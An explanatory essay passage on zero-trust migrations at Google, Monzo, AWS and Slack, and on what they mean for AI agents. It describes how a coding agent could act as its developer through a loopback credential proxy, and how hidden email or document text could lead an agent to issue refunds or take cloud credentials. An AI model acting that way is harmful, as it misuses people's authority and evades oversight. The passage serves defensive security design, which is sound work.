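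The change caused little disruption for its size. BeyondCorp's share of Google's support issues fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and the project caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal changes. Peck and colleagues also judge, from rough estimates, that easier remote work was worth more than the whole project cost. They give no comparable figure for attacks prevented, so their evidence is much stronger on whether people could keep working than on how much safer the company became.

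### From proving to assuming

At first, Google moved a device only after showing that its user could work on the new network. This kept disruption low, but the number of devices left to move could grow. New computers had no traffic history, so they started on the old network. People still on the old network could also adopt or write new programs that depended on direct connections.

Once the engineers had dealt with the most common incompatible programs, they switched from "Prove the user will be successful before migrating their devices," as Peck and colleagues put it, to assuming success and migrating them. They went through the offices site by site and assigned every device to the new network unless its user had an exception because their job required a program that still didn't work there.

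Google first asked for proof that people could work without the trusted network, and only later assumed that they could. If it had begun with that assumption, everyone who relied on shared network drives or specialist design software would have lost them on the first day. If it had kept asking for proof, new dependencies might have appeared as fast as engineers removed old ones. Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) later explained why in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust*: "When ambient privilege exists, expect systems and users to become dependent on it."

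### The last fifth

According to Gonçalves and colleagues, the last 20% of the migration took disproportionate effort. Much of it involved software from other companies. Some programs used web traffic but could not easily present a certificate. Others needed direct connections that did not use web protocols, or identified callers by network address. Some had many users but no official support inside Google, and had worked only because the old network allowed almost everything. Financial operations, the physical security of buildings, and other critical work depended on programs like these.

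Google had too many employees to review exceptions by hand, so full-time staff could give themselves permission to stay on the old network by choosing from a list of tasks known to be incompatible with the new one. Temporary workers and vendors had to request permission through a manager. Support teams could request new categories of exception, so the list grew.

A few exceptions let any company device on the new network connect directly to printers, to other machines by SSH (an encrypted way to operate a computer remotely), and to the chat servers that Google's reliability engineers used in emergencies. The engineers called these exceptions "holes". The holes kept the business running but lasted much longer than anyone had expected, partly because so many people used them that it was hard to name one executive responsible for them.

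Once most of the company had moved, managers lost interest. Money for the remaining cases ran short, and Google switched off the analysis pipeline that had found incompatible programs. The number of people with exceptions kept growing. These people were in broad groups of a few dozen to several thousand, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what each group needed.

In the more reassuring 2016 article, Osborn and colleagues wrote that software enforced an owner and an expiry date for every exception. In 2023, Gonçalves and colleagues listed expiry and renewal among the lessons learned. The two accounts may describe different things, since the 2016 passage is about services and the 2023 one is mainly about people who stayed on the old network. Even so, a company that copied the 2016 description could easily think it had solved a problem that Google was still working on in 2023.

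When the pandemic closed Google's offices in 2020, employees lost direct access to the old network, which existed only inside the offices. Some could operate their office computers remotely, but others could not. Many teams turned to the company VPN, which BeyondCorp was meant to replace. Google accepted this as a compromise, provided they also used the VPN when they came back to the office, and revoked these users' access to the old network.

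A VPN still grants access based on network address. But this one had written rules about which traffic it allowed, and each necessary connection had a known owner. Nobody could come to depend on a connection that the rules did not already allow. Google could also move from it to a better design, a "microsegmented" VPN, which lets each user reach only a fixed set of servers.

The team closed the holes one at a time. It moved printing to an outside cloud service, routed SSH through a dedicated proxy, and moved the emergency chat servers to Google's production infrastructure behind the access proxy. The chat servers needed particular care because engineers must be able to reach them when other systems have failed.

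The team announced a date for moving the people who still had exceptions, moved them over several days, and let anyone opt out for a limited time. To opt out, an employee had to describe the task that needed the old network and, if possible, name someone who supported it. Google used these answers to recover some of the knowledge it had lost when it turned off the pipeline. Some large groups turned out to have no support team, and used the project's escalation process to find one that would take responsibility.

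Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that unused exceptions expire automatically, if the company has logs that show whether they are used, and that someone other than the user decide who is eligible. They reject waiting for teams to update their own systems. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018), drawing on their work on device security, add in *BeyondCorp* that if people renew an exception forever, the rule is not working and needs a redesign. In June 2023, about twelve years after Google began to rethink its network, some specialized uses still depended on the VPN.

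### The proxy that adds credentials

Google's solution for command-line programs may matter for agents. The access proxy requires a certificate from the device and a login from the user, and many command-line programs, unlike browsers, cannot supply both. Google wrote a replacement for cURL, a common tool for sending web requests, that can supply them. For other programs, it installed a small proxy on the employee's computer. The program sends an ordinary request to this local proxy, which adds the user's and the device's credentials and forwards the request to the access proxy.

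The local proxy listens on the loopback address. Gonçalves and colleagues describe it in two sentences and don't mention any check on which program is calling it. Peck and colleagues describe an earlier version that supplied the machine's certificate, and they don't mention a check either. Google may well have such a check.

The rest of this argument is inferred from the design. If the local proxy accepts any program on the computer that can connect to it, each of those programs can act as the employee. Nobody has reported such an attack. The proxy would combine two forms of implicit authorization described earlier: a loopback service without a login and a gateway that uses credentials its callers do not have.

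Suppose a developer is allowed to use 30 internal web applications and asks a coding agent on the same laptop to fix a bug. The agent needs only the code-review tool, but it could also send requests through the local proxy to the other 29, which might include the expenses system and the staff directory. The access proxy would identify a real employee on a healthy company laptop and approve the requests. Finer rules in the applications would not stop them either, because those rules would check the developer's permissions. The logs would record the requests under the developer's name.

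How much access the local proxy adds depends on what the agent can already do. An agent with full control of the developer's account could probably use the browser's open sessions or run the approved command-line tools, so it would gain little. The proxy adds more for an agent that cannot read the developer's files or keys but can still open network connections. A single open port on the loopback address would let that agent use the developer's credentials, though not copy them, even though its owner may think it has none.

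Researchers knew about the general problem before agents arrived. *Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao and colleagues, 2018) studied poorly secured communication between programs on one computer, and listed shared home computers and machines with guest accounts among those at risk. In the same year, King and colleagues wrote that employees' devices had become "the new perimeter", and that advanced attackers try to reuse the credentials and trust they find there. Google's main protection was to allow only approved software to run, which would stop most malware but not an agent the company had approved and installed.

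To narrow the gap, the local proxy could use the operating system to identify which program opened the connection, or forward requests only to applications on a short list for that program. The company could also run the agent in a virtual machine, which has its own loopback address. Google's staff have since acknowledged the broader problem. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) write that BeyondCorp assumed human users, and they describe an agent with its user's full permissions as exploitable "ambient authority".

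### What other companies cannot copy

Google had advantages that few other companies share. Most of its internal business applications were built for the browser, which Peck and colleagues call "somewhat unique in the industry". The applications ran on standard central hosting, and Google already had a proper inventory of most of them. In many cases, Google could move an application just by changing its DNS entry, the record that turns a web address into a network address. A company whose finance department uses a desktop program from a defunct vendor would start with the kind of case that Google left until last.

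Google also had most of the access proxy before it began. Max Saltonstall, a co-author of several of the articles, said in Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) that the team adapted the servers that already stood in front of Google's public services. Those servers already balanced load and protected against floods of traffic. Other companies can now buy an access proxy, so this advantage has shrunk. But a bought proxy doesn't come with a list of the company's internal services or of who should be able to use them.

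Google still expected to keep some privileged networking so that engineers could maintain the network and get in during an outage. A company that puts every tool behind one proxy needs another way in to repair the proxy when it fails, and that access needs its own protection.

For the online shop, BeyondCorp's most important limit is that it deals with employees and their devices. It would have put the clerks' refund screen behind the proxy and moved their computers off the privileged network. But the support agent runs on a server next to the refund service, so these changes would not affect its connection. The refund service would have to refuse direct calls, and the shop would then need another way to identify the programs with good reason to make them. Google built a separate system for this, BeyondProd, which Google Cloud's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and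 BeyondProd* describes as a similar approach to protecting services.

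## Calls between services at Google and Monzo

In 2007, about four years before it rethought its office network, Google started developing Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), a system in which two programs identify themselves to each other and encrypt what they send. By 2017, ALTS protected calls between Google's services by default, on the order of ten billion a second, according to Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017). Most agent tools are services that other programs call, so ALTS is a closer precedent for them than BeyondCorp, which relied on a person to log in.

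ALTS gives each program a *workload identity*, a credential that proves which program is calling, not which person or machine. A network address doesn't reliably identify a program, because Google runs many copies of a program and moves them between machines. With workload identities, the online shop's refund service could tell the clerks' screen from the support agent even if both ran on the same machine.

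### How a program gets a certificate

A person can remember a password, but someone has to store a program's password where the program can read it, and others may then read it too. Google avoids this by having the software that starts a program also give it an identity. That software is Borg, which decides which machines run which programs. It works as follows:

1. An engineer asks Borg's central controller to run a program under a particular name, such as "refund-service-prod".
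2. The controller checks that the engineer may run programs under that name.
3. It chooses a machine, issues a certificate containing the name and a matching private key, and sends both to the machine over an encrypted connection.
4. The program uses the certificate and key whenever it calls another service. About every two days, the controller issues new certificates to all running programs.

Without the check in step 2, anyone able to start a program could name it after the clerks' screen and request refunds. Google also controls who can issue certificates. Every production machine has a list of the issuers allowed to create certificates for each identity. In Google's example, an employee called Mallory makes a certificate in the name of the network administrator. The program that Mallory contacts rejects the connection because Mallory is not an approved issuer for that identity.

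Before a program starts, Google also checks automatically that a second engineer reviewed its code and that Google's own build system produced the program, according to the company's paper on BeyondProd, last updated in May 2024.

Companies without Borg can use SPIFFE, an open standard that Uber, Stripe and Netflix run in production, according to *AIP* (2026). SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* describes the standard's three parts. A SPIFFE ID is the program's name, written like a web address (spiffe://shop.example/support-agent). A verifiable identity document, often a certificate, carries the name in a form other programs can check. The Workload API is a service, usually on the same machine, that gives the program its certificate and private key.

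The Workload API has no login and gives credentials to local programs that present none of their own. SPIFFE requires the software behind it to identify the caller by other means, such as querying the operating system for the process that opened the connection, whereas the loopback tools accept any program on the computer. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference implementation, does this. A SPIRE helper on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is running on. When a program requests a certificate, the helper queries the operating system or the container software to identify that program. A program with no right to an identity should get an error.

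Programs keep their connection to the Workload API open and receive new certificates through it, which makes short lifetimes practical. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which each certificate lasts one hour.

### How two programs identify each other

With ordinary HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. With *mutual TLS*, the caller presents one too. If the clerks' screen calls the refund service:

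1. The refund service sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The screen checks that the company's certificate authority signed the certificate and that it contains the refund service's name.
2. The screen sends its own certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far.
3. The refund service checks the certificate and the signature. A program that had only copied the screen's certificate would fail here, because it would not have the private key.
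4. Both sides encrypt their later messages with keys they agreed on during the exchange.

ALTS has its own messages for this, but the receiving application also learns the caller's verified name and can use it to decide what the caller may do. SPIFFE also supports signed tokens, but it recommends certificates wherever possible because anyone who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the program.

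*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (NIST SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) covers this kind of system. Ideally, it says, services would authenticate each other on every request, but this would disrupt response times too much. It recommends authenticating once per connection and keeping connections short, for example 15 to 30 minutes. An agent that makes two calls a second could send 3,600 requests in 30 minutes after proving its identity once. That is acceptable if something still checks the content of each request.

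### Where the rule on callers applies

Mutual TLS would identify the support agent to the refund service, but the service might still pay. *Federating Trust Perimeters* notes that SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", so another component has to check the caller's name against a rule.

At Google, a system called service access management holds these rules. BeyondProd's documentation follows a request for a user's data to show how it works. The user logs in through a front-end service, which receives a short-lived ticket naming the user and forwards it to a storage service. The storage service then checks that:

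- the front end has a valid certificate that nobody has revoked
- the front end may call this service and present users' tickets
- the ticket is valid
- the user named in the ticket may see the data

If any check fails, the storage service rejects the request. Google added the tickets because knowing which service is calling is often not enough to decide whether to release a particular person's data.

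Google put ALTS into the shared code library that its services already used to call one another, so individual teams had little to do. A company whose services have no such library can use a *service mesh*, which routes each program's traffic through a small proxy beside it, called a sidecar. The sidecars handle certificates and check the rules, so existing programs don't have to be rewritten. Chandramouli and Butcher give an example rule that lets one service call another only on port 443, with GET (the HTTP method for reading), and at the path "/public". With rules like this, the shop could let its support agent open tickets and read orders and parcel statuses, and refuse all its other requests.

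Chandramouli and Butcher say callers must not be able to bypass the sidecar. They also recommend checking the identity and permissions of both the end user and the service, as Google does.

### Monzo starts with its ledger

Google built much of this into its own infrastructure. Monzo, a British bank, had to add rules to a platform where every service could already call every other. When Monzo published an account of the project in November 2019, it had more than 1,500 services and over 9,300 connections between them. With 1,500 services, there are about 2.25 million possible pairs of caller and destination, so its services needed roughly 0.4% of the connections open to them. The security team wanted a platform that could, in theory, run malicious code without risk.

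The team started with the ledger, the service that records customers' balances and every movement of money. Rose and colleagues suggested starting with a low-risk process, so they would probably have advised against this. But Monzo's finance team was keen to restrict access to the ledger and willing to help, and many low-risk services would not have had such a motivated owner.

To find the ledger's callers, engineers wrote a program called rpcmap, which searched the platform's Go source code for anything that appeared to call another service. It made mistakes, so they checked its list of callers by hand. They used a standard feature of Kubernetes, the software that runs Monzo's services, to make the ledger accept only callers with labels on the list. They stored the list with the ledger's code, and the finance team had to review every addition.

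This worked for the ledger, but the team found four reasons why it would not work for 1,500 services:

- Engineers had no safe way to test a rule before it started blocking traffic.
- Many teams did not want to review every new caller of their service.
- Engineers would have to edit Kubernetes configuration files, which they rarely did and could easily get wrong.
- Restoring an earlier version of a service would also restore its old list of callers, suddenly blocking any that the team had added since.

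To fix the last problem, Monzo moved each rule from the service receiving the call to the service making it. If the emoji service calls the ledger, the emoji service's code includes a small file named after the ledger. Restoring an old version of the ledger then doesn't change its callers' permissions.

The calling team maintains the file with help from rpcmap, which checks the code whenever an engineer uploads a change. Another person must review the file. The ledger's owners can also ask to review any file with the ledger's name, even in another team's code. When Monzo deploys a service, its software converts the files into network labels, so engineers never edit the labels themselves.

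### Finding the calls that rpcmap missed

Monzo tested the rules in log-only mode. Its engineers added a final network rule that logged and allowed any call that a service's own policy would have refused. They worried that a bad policy could produce enough log entries to disrupt the platform, so they wrote another program that only counted the packets. They turned on full logging after the counts showed the volume would be small.

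The team first generated rule files for every service, then applied the policies in a test environment identical to the live platform. The logs showed calls that rpcmap had missed. Engineers fixed most of these by adding a code comment naming the destination, and manually covered the few services not written in Go. Within a couple of days, the test environment had no unexplained violations, and Monzo began blocking forbidden calls there. After that, a developer who forgot a rule would normally find out before the code reached customers.

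On the live platform, Monzo first set alerts for violations without blocking them, then used logs to find calls its rules had missed until none were left. It planned to wait another month before blocking anything, in case some connections were very rarely used. Monzo's statement that a service could now call only six others on average (9,300 divided by 1,500) therefore describes the rules, not what the live platform enforced when the post appeared, since a forbidden call would have set off an alert but still succeeded.

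The average of six also counts only direct calls. If each service called six others and forwarded whatever it received, a request could reach up to 42 services within two steps and 258 within three. Most services accept only particular requests, so an attacker would probably reach far fewer. But Monzo's rules control only which services each service may call, not what it may ask for. Chandramouli and Butcher consider label-based rules a strong improvement on older network rules, but note that label-based rules typically can't check individual requests. Such rules would not limit the shop's support agent to the three actions it needs.

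Automating the lists was worthwhile because the platform kept growing, and it had more than 2,000 microservices by March 2022 (Monzo, 2022). The team also reused its counting and logging tools for a project on connections to the internet, described in Monzo's *Controlling outbound traffic from Kubernetes*. The team again began without knowing which services needed internet access.

### The setting that accepts both kinds of traffic

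A service that suddenly requires mutual TLS will refuse every caller without a certificate, including legitimate ones. Several service meshes have a transitional setting that lets a service accept both authenticated and plain traffic. Istio's *Mutual TLS Migration* explains how to use its version, called "permissive". Programs with sidecars automatically use mutual TLS with one another, while older programs without them continue to send plain traffic. Operators can see on a dashboard which programs still send plain traffic, move them into the mesh, and then switch the service to "strict" so that it accepts only mutual TLS. Teams can move their programs in any order and don't have to move them all at once.

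During the transition, a plain call can succeed where an authenticated one would fail. By default, Istio makes no authentication or authorization checks on plain traffic in permissive mode. HashiCorp's *Migrate your services to service mesh with permissive mTLS*, a tutorial for the competing mesh Consul, includes a rule that denies every call. One service still reaches another because Consul applies such rules only to mutual TLS connections. If the shop wrote a rule forbidding its support agent to issue refunds but never gave the agent a sidecar, the agent's calls would arrive as plain traffic and the refund service would issue the refunds. The agent would lose that access only when someone added it to the mesh.

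According to Istio, operators who can't move all their services into the mesh will have to stay in permissive mode, and this can continue indefinitely. One old accounting script outside the mesh could keep the refund service open to everyone who can connect. The operators have little reason to notice, because nothing fails and the dashboard may show that almost all traffic has a certificate.

Defaults affect how likely this is. Istio accepts both kinds of traffic unless an operator changes the setting. Consul refuses plain traffic unless an operator allows it, and HashiCorp's *Onboard services in transparent proxy mode* recommends allowing it only temporarily. A third mesh, Linkerd, lets all traffic through by default, whether or not the caller has authenticated, according to its *Authorization Policy*. A company that installs Linkerd could therefore have encrypted connections everywhere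 but no restrictions on callers.

HashiCorp suggests watching each service's count of plain connections and switching the service to the strict setting once the count has stopped rising for long enough. It also provides a command that lists services still in the permissive setting. Google's trouble with long-lived exceptions suggests each service on that list should also have an owner and an end date.

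### Listing what an agent will call

Much of Monzo's method depended on reading source code to find what each service called, after which a reviewer decided whether those calls were acceptable. This would not work for the shop's support agent, because the model writes the addresses, so they aren't in the code. A program like rpcmap would either find no destination or have to permit all of them. Someone would have to decide what the agent should be able to call without a list of existing calls to start from.

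Violations recorded in log-only mode also become harder to interpret. At Monzo, a violation during the rollout usually meant that rpcmap had missed a legitimate call. A violation by the support agent could mean that the shop forgot a rule, that the model was trying to work around an outage, or that a customer's email contained hidden instructions. Someone would have to check what the agent was doing to find out which. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend observing which requests services make and then allowing only the legitimate ones. If nobody reviewed the agent's requests first, this method could permanently allow a call that the agent had improvised.

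The shop could make code analysis useful again by replacing the general HTTP tool with three fixed tools, one each for reading orders, checking parcels and opening tickets. Each tool would be ordinary code with a known destination. The model would choose the tool and its inputs, such as an order number, but could no longer supply an address. The agent would be less flexible, and engineers would have to write a new tool whenever it needed another service. The tools would also have to be the agent's only way to send requests, which would be hard to enforce for a coding agent that can run any program it writes.

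Enforcement carries over to agents much better, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. If the refund service accepts only authenticated callers and the support agent isn't on its allowlist, the refund fails whatever the model writes. Monzo's review process would also work, because a developer who wanted to give the agent access to refunds would have to add a file that the refund team could see and reject.

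### The person and task behind a request

Suppose the shop does let its support agent issue refunds. A clerk asks the agent to refund a broken kettle, and a few minutes later a fraudster's email tricks it into refunding something else. Both requests carry the same certificate, so the certificate does not distinguish them. Reviewing the agent's code before it starts would not help either, because the email arrives afterwards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes the general point that a workload identity confirms what a program is, but an agent's behaviour also matters.

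Google's tickets add the user's identity, as do the user tokens that Chandramouli and Butcher recommend. Both are designed for requests that start with a user's action, but a support agent may start work when an email arrives or a timer goes off, with nobody logged in. Even when a clerk is logged in, the ticket identifies the clerk but not the refund the clerk wanted.

Many agents don't even pass on the user's identity. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents on its own platform that log in with a fixed name and secret, then call tools without indicating who the work is for. Mutual TLS alone cannot fix this. It authenticates the two ends of one connection, as *AI Identity* explains, so if a request passes through a gateway, the next service receives only the gateway's certificate.

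Red Hat's later demonstration adds a signed token. In it, a user called Alice asks an agent to summarize a document. The service hosting the agent identifies itself to the document service with a certificate, and the token names both the agent and Alice. The document service allows only actions that both Alice and the agent have permission to take. Someone who stole the token would also need a valid certificate to get the document. A proxy obtains the token, so the agent's code doesn't need to handle logins. The demonstration is experimental and not a supported product.

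Certificates can also be narrower. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that starts a separate copy of an agent for each user and conversation, gives it a new certificate, and deletes its identity when it stops, by default after five minutes without activity. Benkovich and Valkov consider an ordinary service mesh too coarse for agents. With this platform, the shop could trace a refund to one conversation, though that conversation may cover several tasks and include a fraudster's text. Separating the tasks would take a credential limited to one task.

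The standards for combining these pieces are unfinished. *AIP* reports that in early 2026, the authorization section of a draft proposal to combine SPIFFE with OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access, read "TODO Security". In November 2026, the method for using SPIFFE credentials to log in to OAuth servers was still a draft, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Even so, *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

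All of this is easier when the company runs the agent itself, because SPIRE identifies a program by inspecting the machine and the process. If a vendor hosted the shop's support agent, the shop could not make those checks and would have to trust the vendor to report correctly which program was calling.

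## Amazon's metadata service and its second version

SPIRE checks which program is requesting a certificate before issuing one, but the service at the fixed address on rented cloud machines, mentioned earlier, gives out credentials without any such check. On EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, the address is 169.254.169.254, and only software on the machine can connect to it directly. A program can use it to look up information about the machine, such as its network settings and storage. If the customer has attached a *role* (a set of permissions for other Amazon services) to the machine, the program can also get temporary credentials for that role.

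This *metadata service* supplied keys automatically and replaced them often. Without it, developers had to write keys into their programs or copy them onto each machine, as AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains. But in the service's first version, one plain request was enough to get the keys. Evan Johnson of Cloudflare wrote in a 2019 post, quoted by SearchSecurity, that "there is no authentication and no authorization to access the service."

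The role belongs to the machine, so every program on it shares the role. Suppose the online shop runs its website and its nightly backup on one machine, and the backup needs a role that can read the customer database. The website can then get the same credentials and read the database too. Amazon's logs would record the role but not which program used it.

### Capital One

Outsiders can't reach the fixed address directly, but they can reach it through any program on the machine that will connect to it for them. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider has chosen. Many servers fetch addresses that their users supply, for instance to show a preview of a link. If the server doesn't restrict the addresses, an outsider may be able to supply an internal one. The request then comes from the server and can reach whatever the server can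 reach. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the outsider supplies a network address instead of a file name.

In March 2019, an intruder copied credit card applications from storage that the US bank Capital One rented from Amazon. Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, wrote for the FBI that a misconfigured firewall had let the intruder's commands reach a server and obtain credentials for a role. The role's name included "WAF", short for web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reported that the intruder used SSRF to get the credentials from the metadata service. The role had permission to read every file in any of the bank's storage folders, access that a firewall is unlikely to need.

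Capital One learned of the intrusion in July from a stranger's email. By then the intruder, former Amazon engineer Paige Thompson, had taken personal data on 98 million Americans from the bank. The bank later paid an $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, 2022).

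Capital One was one of many victims. Thompson had scanned millions of Amazon addresses for weaknesses, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest, 2025). She obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and data from at least 30. She downloaded data only where the credentials permitted it, so some of the other organizations may have kept their data safe because their roles had fewer permissions.

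Amazon and its critics disagreed about whose fault this was. Banking Dive reported that Stephen Schmidt, then head of security at AWS, told Senator Ron Wyden that SSRF had played a part but was not the "primary factor". He pointed to permissions, which customers control. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had dealt with SSRF several years earlier (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*).

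Schmidt was right that a narrower role would have limited the loss. But customers could not add a login to the metadata service. In November 2019, four months after the bank disclosed the breach, Amazon changed how the service worked for everyone.

### What the second version changes

In the second version, a program gets credentials in three steps:

1. It sends a PUT request, a type that programs normally use to store data, and says how long a session it wants, up to six hours.
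2. The service returns a secret token.
3. The program includes the token in a header, a labelled line at the top of a request, whenever it asks for metadata or credentials.

The service also limits how far the token can travel. Every packet on a network carries a counter, typically starting at 64, and each machine that passes the packet on subtracts one. When the counter reaches zero, the packet is discarded. By default, the service sends the token with the counter at 1, so the token can reach a program on the same machine but no further.

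Each measure works against a particular kind of accidental forwarding:

| Measure | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| PUT request for a token | Misconfigured firewalls, most of which don't forward PUT requests | The few that do |
| Token in a header | SSRF flaws that let an outsider choose only the address | Flaws that also let the outsider choose the request type and headers and read the reply |
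| No token for requests with an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies usually add | Misconfigured proxies | Proxies that don't add the header |
| Limit of one network hop | Machines that someone has accidentally set up as routers | Any program on the machine itself |

AWS studied real flaws and found that the PUT request and the token together protect against "the vast majority" of SSRF vulnerabilities. Requiring a fixed header would have been simpler but less effective, because many of the flaws also let an attacker set headers.

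AWS calls this "session authentication", but the token doesn't identify the caller. It shows only that the caller could send a PUT request, read the reply and send another request from the same machine. Nobody has to issue the token to an approved program because, in AWS's words, "the software gets it for itself".

The second version leaves $R(c)$ unchanged for a program $c$ on the machine, which can still get the role's credentials. It shrinks $R^*$ for outsiders, because many programs that used to forward outsiders' requests to the service no longer can. The service still gives credentials to any caller that can reach it, but fewer callers can.

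### Five years of changing defaults

AWS left both versions switched on in 2019, because customers had tools and scripts that used the first. A customer had to turn the first version off to get the full benefit, since an attacker could otherwise just use that one. AWS then changed the defaults in stages, most of which appear in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023):

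- In February 2020, it began checking that new products in its marketplace worked with the second version.
- In March 2023, it released Amazon Linux 2023, an operating system that uses the second version by default.
- In November 2023, it made the quick-start options in its web console launch machines that accept only the second version.
- In March 2024, it added a setting that makes the second version the default for all new machines in an account, one region at a time.
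- From mid-2024, it planned for newly released machine types to use only the second version by default, though customers could turn the first back on.

*Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describes a stricter account setting that AWS has since added. When the setting is on, attempts to launch a machine that accepts the first version fail, and nobody can turn the first version back on for a machine that has it off. Machines that already accept the first version keep working as before.

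In 2023, AWS still called both versions "fully secure", which probably made it harder for a security team to persuade other teams to spend weeks updating old software.

### New machines and old ones

The best figures on adoption of the second version come from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, including a tool for this migration. *From Detection to Enforcement* (Datadog, 2024) reports that 21% of machines accepted only the second version in 2023 and 32% did in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) puts the share at one in two. The sample is thousands of organizations that use Datadog's products, and companies that pay for monitoring may be more careful than most. *State of Cloud Security* (Datadog, 2026), published in November, gives no figure for enforcement, so it isn't clear whether the rise has continued.

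In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks accepted only the second version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Datadog credits the newer defaults for part of the improvement, but a default in the web console doesn't affect machines that a company launches with its own scripts. Still, 58% of the new machines accepted the first version, almost five years after AWS introduced its replacement.

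The new defaults did not change machines that were already running. Suppose the shop has 100 machines, replaces 70 of them every month and never replaces the other 30. If every new machine used the default, the share on the second version would reach 70% within a month and stay there. The 30 old machines are also likely to run the oldest software, which people are reluctant to change. But the default does stop the problem from growing, which Google found hard to do while its new computers still started on the old network.

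Much of the remaining exposure had no technical reason. Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only the second version in the previous two weeks, but only 32% enforced it. So on roughly 38% of machines, the first version was on but unused. Datadog concludes that their owners could have turned it off with no functional impact. Two weeks is too short to be sure, since a quarterly job might still need the first version. But the risk is small, because the setting takes effect immediately on a running machine and an administrator can reverse it just as fast.

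In 2024, 22% of organizations enforced the second version on none of their machines, and 23% enforced it on all of them.

### How Slack moved 60,000 machines

Datadog divides the migration into four stages: discovery, attribution, migration and enforcement. Slack's *Our Journey Migrating to AWS IMDSv2* covers all four. Slack had about 60,000 machines in hundreds of Amazon accounts, and many teams ran them.

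Discovery means finding the machines that still use the first version. This was easier for Slack than the equivalent work had been for Google or Monzo, because AWS counts calls to the first version on each machine. Slack wrote a program that collected the counts from all its accounts and showed them on a dashboard.

Attribution means finding out whose software is making the calls. Slack already recorded an owner for every account, so it knew which team to contact. But a machine may run dozens of programs, and the count of calls doesn't distinguish between them. AWS offers a tool that does, and Slack packaged it so that teams could install it themselves. The tool didn't work on Slack's older Ubuntu machines, where engineers had to combine information from other tools to identify the program. On some development machines, they gave up trying to identify it, turned off the first version of the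 metadata service and listed what broke.

In the migration stage, teams updated their software. Scripts were easy to change, but services in various programming languages took more work, mostly upgrading to newer versions of Amazon's code libraries. After those upgrades, the number of machines using the first version of the metadata service fell steeply.

Enforcing the second version took the most tooling. Slack changed the shared templates that teams use to create machines, so that new machines accepted only the second version. It kept a list of exempt accounts for teams that weren't ready, and shortened the list as they finished. It then added a policy that stopped all other accounts from launching machines with the first version enabled or re-enabling it later.

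The policy didn't apply to the company's top-level account, or to machines that Amazon's autoscaling service starts when traffic rises. Slack therefore set up alerts to notify the responsible team when a machine launched with the first version on. It also wrote a program, IMDSv1 Terminator, that searches Slack's accounts for machines with the first version on and turns it off. The program reported hundreds of corrections at first, but the reports stopped once it had worked through the old machines.

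Without that program, Slack's old machines would have kept the first version until somebody replaced them. Slack doesn't say how long the whole project took.

A company that can't yet update all its machines can protect its most important data first, much as Monzo started with its ledger. AWS marks every set of credentials with the version of the service that supplied them, so the owner of a storage folder can refuse credentials from the first version. The mark doesn't identify the program that asked for the credentials.

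### An agent that can run commands

If the shop finishes all four stages and then installs an AI agent on one of its machines, the agent's tools determine whether the second version offers any protection.

If the agent can only fetch web pages, the second version probably helps. A customer's email might cause the model to supply the metadata service's address, but the tool can't send a PUT request or add the token. An HTTP tool that also lets the model choose the request type and headers removes that protection.

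An agent that runs commands on the machine can request a token and then the credentials, just as a legitimate script would. The hop limit doesn't stop it because nothing has to leave the machine. If hidden text in a document led the agent to do this, the service would receive a normal request. The count of calls to the first version would stay at zero, so the dashboard that guided the migration would show nothing wrong.

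Datadog describes a malware family, Shai-Hulud, that already takes credentials from the metadata service, among other places, and spreads through shared software packages. In the same 2026 sample, 60% of organizations were running package versions less than a day old. A coding agent that installs packages as it works could bring in such malware even if nobody had attacked the model.

Putting the agent in a container, which separates its files and network from the rest of the machine, may help less than its owner expects. A container with its own network is usually one hop further from the metadata service, so a limit of one hop would keep the agent out. But legitimate programs in containers often need credentials, and AWS advises a limit of two for machines that host containers. Two is also the default for machine images marked as requiring the second version, unless the customer chooses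 otherwise. A company that moves to a newer image for better security could therefore give a containerized agent access to the machine's credentials.

The more reliable protections limit what can be taken. AWS lets customers turn off the metadata service, which suits an agent's machine if nothing on it needs a role. Otherwise, a customer can put the agent on its own machine, with a role that covers only the agent's work. Many companies would have to narrow their roles first. In 2024, Datadog found that 17.6% of EC2 machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to read everything in an account's storage. A rule that accepts a role's credentials only from the company's own network would stop a thief from using them elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop the agent, which is already on that network.

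## OpenClaw and trust in connections from the same machine

OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that people run on their own computers, had the same weakness as Amazon's metadata service. It trusted callers because they connected from the machine it ran on. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025. Its owner sends it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app, and a language model carries them out with tools that can run commands and control a browser. The project was called Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot from January 27 and OpenClaw from January 30 (Willison, 2026).

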